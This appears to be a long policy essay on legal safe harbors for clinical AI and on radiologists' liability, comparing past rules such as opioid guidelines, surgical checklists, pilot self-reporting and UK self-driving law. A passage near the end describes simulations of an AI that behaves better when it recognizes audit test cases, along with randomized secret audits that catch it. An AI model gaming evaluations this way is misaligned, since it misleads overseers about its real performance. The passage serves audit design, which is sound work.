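*Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues, 2022) examined insurance records for nearly 200,000 patients on stable long-term opioid doses who showed no signs of misuse. Over about the next ten months, an estimated 1.10% of patients whose doses fell gradually would overdose, attempt suicide or report suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.96% of those whose doses stayed the same. The estimate was 1.28% for patients who stopped abruptly, but so few did that the higher figure could be due to chance.

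The results varied by dose. Among patients taking at least 200 milligrams a day, tapering was associated with an increase from 1.25% to 1.64%. Among those taking 50 to 89 milligrams, there was no clear difference. Tapering therefore looked most dangerous for the patients furthest above the guideline's threshold, whom a rigid rule would affect most.

Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, compared 19,377 patients' rates of overdose and mental health crises before and after their doses were reduced. One to two years after tapering began, the rate of overdose or withdrawal was 57% higher and the rate of mental health crises was 52% higher. Doctors may taper patients who are already getting worse, so tapering may not have caused all of the increase. Neither study shows which patients had agreed to the change.

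Tapering may also help some patients. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* followed adults who had recently begun long-term treatment at high doses. Those who started tapering within three months had a lower risk of overdose over the following year. A doctor needs to know how long a patient has been taking the drug, but a dose limit doesn't account for that.

Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, who wrote the guideline, objected to its misuse in *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing* (2019). They warned that inflexible limits and sudden discontinuation were likely to harm patients, and that expecting doctors to manage the risks of high doses could backfire, because some would find it easier to dismiss patients who took them. The revised guideline, *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022), linked misapplication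 of the earlier one to untreated pain, withdrawal, overdose and suicidal behavior. It moved specific doses from the main recommendations to the notes that follow them, to discourage people from treating the doses as fixed limits.

The exceptions in the original text had not been enough. An insurer or clinic manager can check a dose in seconds, but has to read the patient's file to judge whether the doctor justified it carefully. An AI protocol that lets doctors overrule the program could fail in the same way if auditors count only how often doctors agree with the program.

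### Surgical checklists on paper and in the operating room

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges, so the checklist deals directly with causes of injury, unlike a grievance procedure.

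*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009), an early study of the checklist, covered eight hospitals in eight countries. After the hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and major complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements at the hospitals could have contributed.

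Ontario then tried surgical checklists across its whole health system, requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Hospitals reported using one in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. A useful benefit was still possible, since the results were compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death. But the measured changes were much smaller than those in the first eight hospitals.

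Ontario's hospitals were safer to begin with, so they had less room to improve. Another likely reason is that many teams filled in the form without having the conversation. *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (Levy et al., 2012) reports observations of 142 operations at an American children's hospital. Records showed that staff had completed the pre-incision part of the checklist every time, but teams carried out an average of four of its 13 checks, and no team carried out all of them.

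The checklist itself can probably reduce surgical complications. Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced it to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The random order makes it much harder to attribute the drop to other changes at the time.

Ontario's rule offered no protection from lawsuits, so these studies can't show how surgeons respond to a safe harbor. They do show that a completed form may prove little. If the children's hospital had been entitled to a defense for using the checklist, its records would have supported that defense in all 142 operations.

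### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots to report their mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Its staff remove identifying details from the reports, look for hazards, and send out warnings.

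A pilot who reports her own mistake to NASA can get limited protection from the FAA. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her license. She must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned about it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it can't have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence to fly. The FAA also must not have found her in violation within the previous five years.

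Courts have enforced the limit to "inadvertent" violations. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), a federal appeals court upheld the suspension of an airline captain who had landed a passenger jet at the wrong airport in Wyoming, even though he had filed a report. The court explained that someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who leaves the cup on the edge of a table has not. By that reasoning, a radiologist who studies a scan and misses a tumor has made an inadvertent error, while one who habitually signs reports without opening the image has not.

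The protection gives a pilot little reason to be less careful. She can't know beforehand whether a mistake will cause an accident, and if it does, she gets no waiver. The protection also doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing. This makes it a poor model for protecting a radiologist after a patient has been harmed, but a better one for near misses, such as a wrong AI answer that a colleague catches in time.

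The number of reports is a very poor measure of how well such a system works. In a made-up example, pilots make 1,000 mistakes one year and report 10% of them, then make 800 the next year and report 20%. Reports rise from 100 to 160 even though flying has become safer. Pilots who suspect that the FAA has noticed a mistake have an extra reason to report it, and several crew members may report the same event. People also can't report mistakes they don't notice, so a hospital with few reports of AI errors may have an excellent AI program, or radiologists who have stopped checking its output.

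It is also hard to measure how many accidents the system has prevented, because it began nationwide all at once, leaving no comparison group, and flying has become safer for many other reasons. The case for it rests mainly on specific hazards that pilots reported and others then fixed.

### Easy to verify, but close to the danger?

Officials could easily verify the required act in all six cases, so ease of verification alone doesn't explain why some rules worked better than others. The cases differ more in how closely the act addressed the danger and in whether anyone revised the rule as conditions changed.

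| Case | What an outsider could verify | Connection to the real danger | Kept up to date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | The hospital used encryption | Good for theft, weak for insiders and lost keys | Blanket exemptions set no minimum quality |
| Harassment procedures | A policy and training existed | Weak, unless managers acted on complaints | Courts accepted them before good evidence existed |
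| Bail recommendations | The judge followed the risk category | Moderate, since the legislature chose the cutoff | Kentucky used the same scoring method until mid-2013 |
| Opioid guideline | The daily dose | Good for new patients, poor for long-term ones | Corrected after six years |
| Surgical checklists | Someone had completed the form | Close, if the team really made the checks | Hospitals could adapt the items |
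| Aviation reports | The pilot reported within ten days | Close, because the report describes the mistake | New reports reveal new hazards |

The checklist is easier to fake than the aviation report, though both deal closely with the danger. A nurse can tick every box without checking anything, but a pilot has to describe what went wrong on a particular flight. The pilot's account may be vague or self-serving, but the pilot must have noticed the mistake to write it. Signing off on an AI program's answer is much more like ticking a box than writing a report.

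Keeping a rule current will probably be harder for AI than it was for opioids. The CDC took six years, from 2016 to 2022, to revise its opioid advice, even though morphine itself did not change. Diagnostic programs change much faster, and each new version may make different mistakes from the ones users learned to look for under the protocol.

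## Safe harbors enacted or proposed for AI

Most of the safe harbors enacted or proposed for AI protect companies rather than the people who use their products. They usually require documents, tests or a certificate, and hardly any require someone to check a particular output. The most prominent proposal for AI users comes from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of US doctors. It is a lobbying position that no law has yet put into effect.

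### What the AMA wants

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a framework for dividing responsibility when clinical AI goes wrong. It built on earlier guidance about how organizations should use and govern such tools (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The framework gives doctors, developers and healthcare organizations separate duties (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*), and the AMA argues that protecting patients requires each of them to answer for its own part. The framework also targets indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These contract terms make one party cover another's losses, so a vendor can use them to make its customers pay for the vendor's mistakes.

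Two weeks later the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance. The AMA would make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors that result from products they require doctors to use.

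The AMA gives sympathetic examples, in which an AI system recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete lab results or an outdated diagnosis and the doctor might have no way to check that information. But by Selbst's reasoning, the doctor already has a good defense in such cases, so a new law would matter mainly when she could have caught the error and didn't.

The AMA's standing policy is more specific about what a doctor must know. Under it, doctors who neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about a technology's quality and safety "should not be held liable for the performance of the technology." *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution submitted to an AMA section, reprints the policy.

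This protection could be read narrowly or very broadly. Suppose the radiologist signs a report without opening the scan, and the program has missed a tumor. On a narrow reading, she isn't liable for the program's error but is still liable for failing to look. On a broad reading, the missed tumor is part of "the performance of the technology," so she is protected as long as she had heard nothing bad about the program, a condition she could meet without checking any of its outputs.

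Elsewhere in the same policy, the AMA does say that clinical decisions influenced by AI must include points where a qualified human can intervene, meaning a licensed doctor who could provide the same service without AI. With few exceptions, that doctor should be able to override the AI. But a doctor can have the power to override an answer without having examined it, and the AMA lists human intervention as a principle of governance, not as a condition of the doctor's protection.

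### Using a product "as intended"

Using a product as intended must at least mean using it for the right purpose, on the right kind of patient and in the right setting. The AMA wants developers to disclose all three, along with detailed instructions. Even this minimum would exclude some careless use. For example, the Alabama clinic that put a 29-year-old through a heart-screening program allegedly meant for older people would have had trouble claiming the protection.

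Whether the doctor must also check the output depends on the product's instructions. Federal law gives some developers a reason to require this check. Software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it is meant to let them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. A doctor who accepts a recommendation without reviewing its basis is arguably not using such software as intended, so the AMA's phrase could be a fairly strict condition for these tools.

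Because the developer writes the instructions, it could tell doctors to verify every output independently, however impractical that is, and then treat every error they miss as misuse. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece, criticizes terms that put all the risk of a model's mistakes onto clinicians' licenses. It advises vendors to state clearly what their products are for and how well they perform, and to offer real indemnification.

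Disclosure can also hurt doctors, because the more a developer publishes about its product's failures, the harder it is for a doctor to argue that she had no reason to know about them. A 60-page document listing every known weakness could satisfy the AMA's demand for transparency while weakening its members' defense. The effect on patient safety depends on whether a working doctor can find the two or three weaknesses that matter for a particular patient.

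The AMA's wording would also probably leave a doctor unprotected if she overrules a correct AI answer, because it covers harm from an AI product and this harm comes from her own judgment. That would add to the legal pressure to agree with AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) brought this pressure to wider attention ten days after the AMA's call.

### Who would be left paying

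Hospitals, vendors and the agencies that license doctors disagree about who should be liable for harm from AI tools. Law360 describes an earlier dispute over principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the licensing agencies. Ehrenfeld, president of the American Medical Association (AMA), said the principles made the doctor solely liable, whereas the AMA believed in "shared liability." Cohen, a Harvard law professor, was also surprised by the emphasis on doctors and suggested that hospital systems should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly.

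Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor their systems' performance, since a hospital may be unable to find flaws in systems it can't inspect. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Tanner (2026) quotes Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, on a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies. The two sides are arguing over who will control and answer for AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. Hospitals fear that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' records.

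AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. This position concerns regulation rather than lawsuits, but it bears on the AMA's plan. If nobody has to monitor a product after its release, doctors may never learn of the concerns that would put them on notice.

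Part of this dispute is over contracts. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides, describes a buyer's market and advises customers to bargain for indemnification, help with monitoring, and developers who carry adequate insurance. That may work for a large hospital chain, but a doctor in a small practice has little bargaining power. *Artificial Intelligence Liability*, a resolution proposed to the Kentucky Medical Association in August 2026, seeks a law against insurance contracts that shift all the blame to doctors who follow an algorithm the insurer requires.

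Trial lawyers and patient advocates generally oppose rules that remove a defendant from a case, and the AMA's plan would remove the doctor, whom patients can most easily sue. The AMA responds that patients could seek compensation from manufacturers, vendors and sometimes health systems. But claims against software developers are hard to win, and insurance pays only when a claim can succeed. Unless lawmakers also made developers easier to sue, some patients would lose their claim against the doctor and get nothing in return. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would help by treating AI systems as products. Doctors and trial lawyers usually oppose each other in malpractice debates, but they share an interest in such a change.

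The AMA also has to explain why doctors should keep authority over AI but not liability for it. In June 2026 it adopted policies calling for "meaningful physician oversight" of AI in medical decisions and insurance reviews. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes a requirement that AI tools work as part of a physician-led team. Keeping authority and giving up liability are consistent if doctors remain liable for poor oversight and are excused only for errors that good oversight would have missed, but they are much harder to reconcile if doctors are excused for both.

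### A driver who is allowed to look away

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects a different kind of AI user and is much clearer about what that user has to do. The Act applies to cars that the government has authorized as able to drive themselves safely and legally without a human monitoring them. The person in the driver's seat while such a car drives itself is the "user-in-charge." She generally commits no offense if the car breaks the law by the way it drives, for example by speeding or running a red light.

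Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway and approaches roadworks it can't handle. It issues a transition demand, a signal for the user to take control within a set time. That period must be long enough for her to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely during it. Her immunity ends when the period does, whether or not she has taken the wheel, so if she ignores the demand, she can be prosecuted like any other driver for what happens next. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, for example by stopping.

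She therefore has to stay awake, fit to drive and able to notice the signal, but she doesn't have to check the car's decisions. This division of work is sensible because drivers quickly stop watching a system that usually works. A company called the authorized self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives, and regulators can fine the company or withdraw its authorization.

The immunity covers criminal offenses, not compensation. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay people injured when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, so protecting the driver does the pedestrian very little harm. American proposals to protect doctors rarely include a similar arrangement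 for compensating patients.

Medicine has few tools that fit this model. A transition demand works only if the system detects that it is in difficulty, and a program that overlooks a tumor gives no warning. Britain holds the company responsible for a silent failure, which is acceptable only because the car must first meet a high safety standard. Under the AMA's policy, developers of autonomous AI must similarly accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. But most medical AI still leaves the decision to a doctor, who is supposed to check the AI's work and so can't be treated like a passenger.

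The British government plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how users-in-charge behave under it.

### Hospital guidance as a possible defense

American hospitals have no comparable immunity, but they could show a jury the guidance on responsible use of AI that the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published in September 2025. The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals. The guidance asks hospitals to set up governance for AI, protect patients' data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, assess risks and bias, monitor how tools perform, report safety problems confidentially and train staff. It is voluntary and creates no legal protection.

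A hospital that followed the guidance could still offer this as evidence of reasonable care, much as a doctor can offer a clinical guideline. If a patient claimed that the hospital had carelessly introduced a faulty program, the hospital could produce its test results, error reports and the minutes of its AI committee. A patient could also use the guidance against the hospital, by showing that it never tested the program on its own patients. The jury would decide how much weight to give this evidence.

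The guidance would make an awkward safe harbor because much of it is open to interpretation. Under it, patients should be notified "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and hospitals should obtain consent where relevant. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) notes that doctors don't normally ask for consent to each device they use, and raises the question of whether every radiologist's report now needs a disclaimer about AI. A hospital couldn't be sure that it had complied until a court had interpreted those words. Maine's vaguer guidelines had the same weakness.

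Compliance would require governance structures, monitoring dashboards and incident reporting, which outsiders can easily verify. An AI committee may do as little as a harassment policy that managers ignore, but measuring a program's error rate addresses the danger directly. Even a hospital that does all of this well has no proof that its radiologist looked at the scan. The guidance could therefore support the hospital's defense as deployer without changing the radiologist's.

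### State and federal shields for companies

Legislatures have been more willing to protect deployers and developers. Texas and Colorado wrote defenses into general AI laws, and Utah wrote one for mental health chatbots. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have rewarded developers for obtaining private certification.

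| Rule | Whom it protects | From what | What they must do | Is checking individual outputs a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (2025 law) | Developers and deployers | Lawsuits by the state attorney general | Discover the violation themselves, for example through testing or a qualifying internal review | No |
| Colorado (2024 text) | Developers and deployers | Attorney general lawsuits over discrimination | Find and fix the violation, and follow a recognized risk framework | No, though people could appeal some decisions to a human |
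| Utah (2025 law) | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Certain state-law claims | File a safety policy, keep records and follow the policy | No, but the supplier must test and monitor the chatbot |
| RISE Act (bill) | Developers of AI that professionals use | Civil lawsuits over errors | Publish technical documents and known weaknesses | No, the professional is expected to do it |
| SB 813 (bill as introduced) | Certified developers | Claims for injury and property damage | Hold a certificate when the harm occurs | No |

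The Texas law took effect in January 2026. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it also substantially complies with the generative AI guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, or with another recognized framework. This gives companies a reason to look for problems, much as the reporting system for pilots does. People often describe the law as a safe harbor for following NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but the defense is a little narrower because the company must also have found the violation itself.

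The defense in the Texas law would not affect a malpractice claim by the radiologist's patient, because only the attorney general can enforce that law, and it mostly forbids deliberate misconduct such as designing AI to encourage self-harm. A separate Texas law from 2025 comes closer to requiring vigilance. It lets doctors use AI in diagnosis only if they review the records the AI creates, but it doesn't protect doctors who do so from lawsuits.

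Colorado's 2024 law was more ambitious, requiring companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans, healthcare and similar matters. A company that carried out the required assessments and gave the required notices would have had a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. The law also included the defense in the table. Colorado postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and give them a way to have a human reconsider unfavorable ones. It drops the general duty of care, so the presumption is no longer needed.

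Utah's defense has the most demanding conditions of the three. The supplier's policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in developing the chatbot, how the supplier tests it, and how it responds when a user may be in immediate danger. The supplier must have filed the policy and been following it at the time of the alleged violation. Because no professional reads each reply before the user sees it, the supplier's testing is the main safeguard.

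Utah is also testing a more direct link between checking an AI's work and trusting it. Under a state pilot, Doctronic, a company cited in Tyroch's resolution as a reason for concern, is allowed to use AI to renew prescriptions. The state and the company announced that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI handled that class alone. Checking every output for a limited period can reveal a program's error rate without relying on doctors to stay alert forever, but 250 cases are too few to reliably detect rare errors. If a program makes a serious error once in 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 will contain none. Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability and that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance.

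### Ball's case for private certification

SB 813 drew on an idea that Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, developed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his plan, the government would license private organizations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Developers could choose whether to join, and those certified would be protected from tort liability for harm caused by customers' misuse of their models.

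Ball thinks that tort law is a poor way to govern a technology that people can use for almost anything. Courts act slowly, different juries may reach different conclusions, and a developer can't easily predict which of its customers' actions it will have to pay for. A specialized private body could employ experts and update its standards much faster than a legislature. The slow correction of the opioid guideline shows why that speed is an advantage.

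Critics reply that developers would shop for the most lenient certifier, since certifiers would compete for their business. Ball anticipates this objection and would have the government audit certifiers, with the power to revoke a bad one's license. Developers it had certified would then lose their protection until they found another certifier, so developers would have a reason to avoid certifiers with poor reputations. This would work only if the government noticed the problem and had the political courage to strip major companies of their protection all at once.

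A second objection, which follows from Shavell's model, is that certified developers would have no legal reason to exceed the standard. A certifier examines a developer's general practices, while a lawsuit can reveal that the developer's engineers knew about a specific defect and shipped the product anyway. The plan could still make AI safer if the standards were much stricter than developers' current practices, but nobody can judge whether they would be until a certifier has written some.

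The effect of Ball's plan on professionals depends heavily on what counts as "misuse." Deliberately using a model to commit fraud clearly qualifies. A developer might argue that a doctor who relied on its model without checking the output had also misused it, particularly if the instructions told her to check. SB 813 as introduced was broader than Ball's plan, because the certificate would have been an affirmative defense to claims of injury or property damage even without proof of misuse. The bill stalled in a California Senate committee in May 2025, and that legislative session has ended.

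### When the professional is the last defendant

The RISE Act would deliberately put professionals in this position. It would protect a developer from civil liability when a "learned professional," such as a doctor or lawyer, used its product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a description of the model, the instructions that shape its behavior, and its known failures and proper uses, and update these within 30 days of finding a serious new failure. Reckless or deliberate misconduct would not be protected. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

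The reasoning resembles a rule for prescription drugs, under which a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor usually doesn't have to warn the patient. The doctor knows the patient and decides whether the drug is suitable. This is reasonable when the doctor can use the warning, but much less so when an AI developer discloses that its program misses 2% of tumors and she can't tell which scans are affected.

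Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a missed tumor causes $1 million of harm, and a jury would put 60% of the blame on the developer, 30% on the radiologist and 10% on the hospital. If the developer becomes immune, the result depends on state law. Some states would still let the jury assign the developer its 60%. The radiologist would then owe $300,000, the hospital would owe $100,000, and the patient would not recover the remaining $600,000. If the jury could divide the blame only between the remaining defendants, in the same proportions as before, the radiologist would owe $750,000 and the hospital $250,000. In states where a patient can collect all the damages from any one defendant, the radiologist might have to pay the full $1 million, with no right to recover part of it from the developer.

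Bearing more of the liability could make a doctor more vigilant, so the RISE Act might weaken checking less than a law that protected doctors for using a product as intended. But the added liability helps only with errors she can catch. For other errors, it gives her a reason to order more biopsies or avoid a useful program.

By avoiding the program, the radiologist could push the developer to improve it, as in the model by Luan and colleagues. But that pressure disappears when the hospital makes the program compulsory, because she can't refuse to use it and the developer gets paid regardless. The AMA demands that whoever requires a product answer for its errors. That rule would be most useful here, because the hospital chooses the product and can threaten to buy another.

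## Designing a safe harbor that rewards checking

Hardly any of these safe harbors would give a radiologist a clear legal reason to look at the scan. A legislature could give her one by protecting her only if she can prove that she checked, but it would have to decide several details with little evidence.

### Which acts should earn protection

A click or a signature is easy to verify, but in the worked example a $1 click was enough to make a self-interested user stop checking. Written reasons for every decision would require more thought, but no radiologist could keep writing them for 60 scans a day. A reasonable compromise is to have the radiologist record her own finding before the program shows its result.

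There is moderate support for having people form their own opinion before they see an AI's advice. *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) describes an experiment in which physicians diagnosed patients from radiological data. They were right about 77% of the time without AI, but only 55% when an AI gave them wrong advice. They seemed to ignore wrong advice more often if they had already made their own assessment. Mayrhofer therefore lists a written first opinion as one precaution an employer could take. A first opinion can't help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake.

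The main drawback is the extra time. Bernstein, who worked on the mock-jury studies, told AJMC (2026) that reading each scan twice takes longer. If the first reading adds 40 seconds per scan, a radiologist who reads 60 scans a day needs another 40 minutes. Unless her hospital reduces her workload, she will probably rush the first reading. The protocol could save time by requiring a first reading only for scans where it is likely to help. Mayrhofer argues that human control prevents more harm when the person and the AI judge cases in different ways.

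The protocol should also require someone to check whether the program suits the patient. Users would soon tick a box marked "within intended use" without checking. Software could instead compare the patient's age and type of scan with the program's approved uses and warn the radiologist if they don't match. A similar warning might have stopped the Alabama clinic from running its heart-screening program on a 29-year-old.

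### Presumption or full defense

A full defense would reassure the radiologist more, but a rebuttable presumption leaves her some reason to be careful beyond the required steps. The presumption could still help her, since about half of the mock jurors in the double-reading experiment faulted a radiologist who had formed her own view first.

The law could strengthen the presumption by controlling for hindsight. An expert who knows where the tumor is will easily find it. A court could instead have five radiologists read the scan among others, without telling them about the lawsuit. If most of them find the tumor, the patient has good evidence that a careful reader would have seen it. This would make claims more expensive, and its effect on doctors' behavior is unknown.

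### When a warning should cancel protection

A radiologist who has completed the required steps may ignore a note in the referral about a persistent cough. If only recklessness cancels her protection, she will probably keep it. Canceling it whenever she ignores a specific warning would give her a reason to do more than the protocol requires, as she should under Shavell's model.

This exception could easily become too broad. The patient's lawyer will argue that the tumor itself was a warning, and accepting that argument would remove the protection whenever a tumor was visible. Only information that the radiologist had before signing should count, such as a symptom in the referral or a message that the program could not analyze the image properly. A weakness mentioned on page 40 of the manual shouldn't count, because nobody can search a manual while reading each scan.

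The evidence for this exception is mostly theoretical. Aviation reporting has a similar limit, protecting pilots only for inadvertent violations, but nobody has measured whether the limit keeps them alert.

### Whether patients can use the protocol too

Maine mostly did not let patients use the protocol in court. Letting them do so would probably change doctors' behavior more, but it could make doctors afraid to depart from the protocol when it is wrong.

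For AI, the law can reduce this problem by treating skipping a check differently from overruling the program. A radiologist rarely has a good reason to skip the check, so patients should be able to use a skipped check as evidence of negligence. But she often has good reasons to overrule the program, so disagreement alone shouldn't count against her. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 people who used a program to detect brain bleeds and found that 32% worried about their legal position when they overrode it.

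Jurors should still hear what the program found, because hiding a correct warning would be unfair to the patient. They should also hear how often it misses problems and raises false alarms. A low miss rate made mock jurors more lenient toward the radiologist, but a low rate of false alarms might help a patient whose radiologist had ignored a warning.

### Who writes the protocol and when it expires

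Hospitals know how their staff work, and developers know their programs, but either could write a protocol that shifts blame to the radiologist. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* proposes letting a developer show reasonable care by following any widely recognized standard. This keeps the law flexible, but developers could choose the easiest standard.

An independent public board would be safer, though slower. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest safeguards for auditors of leading AI developers. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A board that writes protocols for radiologists could adopt similar rules, and should include patients and researchers who study human error.

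Any approved protocol also needs an expiry date, because AI programs change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, applies the same idea to a deployer's permission to use an AI system. Approval would cover one exact configuration and a stated mix of cases. It would end on a set date, or earlier if monitoring set off an alarm or someone changed the system. A hospital that carried on anyway would be breaking a duty in its own filed record, so the patient wouldn't have to prove that carrying on was unreasonable. An airworthiness certificate works in a similar way, since it stays valid only while the aircraft gets the required maintenance.

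Alarms are too unreliable to replace a fixed date. When an AI's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% in deVadoss's simulations, the alarm went off after an average of 55 more cases. When the rate rose only to 8%, the alarm went off in just 45% of runs, after an average of 490 cases. The simulations didn't involve a real AI system, but small declines are also hard to detect in practice.

Expiry can also be too strict. If every software update ended approval, radiologists would often be unprotected. Htin describes a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) process in which developers specify in advance what they plan to change and how they will test it. Approval could continue through updates that follow such a plan.

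Withdrawing a program can harm patients too, because someone has to read the scans without it. deVadoss shows that a regulator who counts only failures will always favor withdrawal if people fail less often than the AI, however expensive their work is. If the AI fails in 8% of cases and people fail in 1%, withdrawal is worthwhile only when replacing the AI costs less per case than 7% of the cost of one failure.

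### How to verify that someone looked

Software can hide the program's result until the radiologist saves her own time-stamped finding. She could defeat this by saving "normal" for every scan and then copying the program. Requiring a minimum reading time would only make her wait. It is better to compare her first findings with later diagnoses over many months, because someone who always enters "normal" will miss every tumor on her first reading.

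When she and the program disagree, she could record which finding she followed and why. Htin suggests something similar for judges, who would enter their reasoning before seeing a defendant's risk score and then reconcile any difference. But written reasons can become stock phrases, and an AI can write convincing ones for her. She might agree with the program just to avoid writing a reason. Auditors should compare a sample of her reasons with the scans, and hospitals shouldn't reward staff for rarely disagreeing.

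Audits work best if nobody knows in advance which cases the auditor will examine. deVadoss proposes that the auditor choose real cases at random and publish a coded record of the choice before work begins. The code hides the selection until afterward and stops the auditor from changing it. An independent expert then judges the selected cases.

deVadoss designed this for AI systems that behave better when they recognize a test, but it would work for people too. One simulation involved an AI that failed in 6% of real cases, above the permitted 5%, but failed much less often in cases it recognized as tests. If it recognized every test case, it passed a 400-case audit 74% of the time. With secretly chosen real cases, it passed only 0.2% of the time.

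Even a secret audit provides little information about one radiologist. If the program is wrong in 2% of her scans, 400 scans will contain only about eight errors. A radiologist who usually catches 70% of errors would catch at least four of the eight 94% of the time, but one who usually catches only 40% would still do so 41% of the time. The results are therefore more useful for judging a department than one radiologist.

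Audits can also overlook small groups of patients. In another of deVadoss's examples, an AI failed in 15% of cases for a group making up 1% of patients, and in 2% of cases for everyone else. It still passed a 400-case audit 85% of the time. Certifying its performance for the small group would take about 31,200 randomly chosen cases.

Hospitals could get more evidence about each radiologist by planting errors in the AI's results. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, the researchers invented the AI's results so they could control how many were wrong. A hospital could add invented results to old scans, mix those scans into the day's work, and reveal each test after the radiologist signs her report. It should never plant a false result in a current patient's scan. If one scan in 200 were a test, a radiologist reading 60 scans a day for 220 days a year would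 see 66 tests a year.

Radiologists might learn to recognize test scans or warn each other about them. Planted errors could also make radiologists distrust the program too much. Mayrhofer describes a study in which people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes preferred human advice, even after seeing that the model was more accurate. The tests should therefore include surprising but correct advice and measure how often radiologists reject it. In the control-room experiment, rare errors during training made people check automation more, but the effect of permanent testing on radiologists is unknown.

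### Private records and tamper-proof logs

These methods would record how long a radiologist spends on each scan, and her employer could use this to make her work faster. In a lawsuit, both sides should be able to see the log for the patient's scan. The radiologist's scores on test scans should stay out of court, because otherwise hospitals would have a reason to make the tests easy. Regulators should still be able to see whether the hospital acted on poor scores. Auditors should remove patients' names from the scans they share.

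The hospital would have to keep each log until the patient's deadline to sue had passed. If it lost one, the court could assume that the missing record would have helped the patient's case. Mayrhofer explains that under a related rule in a European proposal on AI liability, courts would have presumed that a defendant had breached its duty if it disobeyed an order to disclose evidence. The European Commission announced the proposal's withdrawal in 2025.

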